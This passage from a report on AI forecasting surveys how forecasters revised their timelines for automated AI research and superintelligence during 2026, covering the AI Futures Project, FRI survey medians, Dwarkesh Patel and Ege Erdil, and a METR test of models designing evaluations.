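The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and expects very rapid progress, was also surprised. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The group made that forecast less than three months before METR's report on Anthropic implied such a speed-up. All of them then moved their forecasts for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027. They rely heavily on METR's estimate, so if the speed-up at Anthropic has the more ordinary cause that nostalgebraist suggests, they have moved their forecasts too far.

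Forecasters now disagree by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming this happens this century. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results, which may explain a little of the gap.

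Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who ran the experiment on training data with Jerry Han, would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI abilities would explode and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

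It is uncertain how much of the progress in mathematics carries over to work that nobody can grade quickly. In its November update, METR tested one such task by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.
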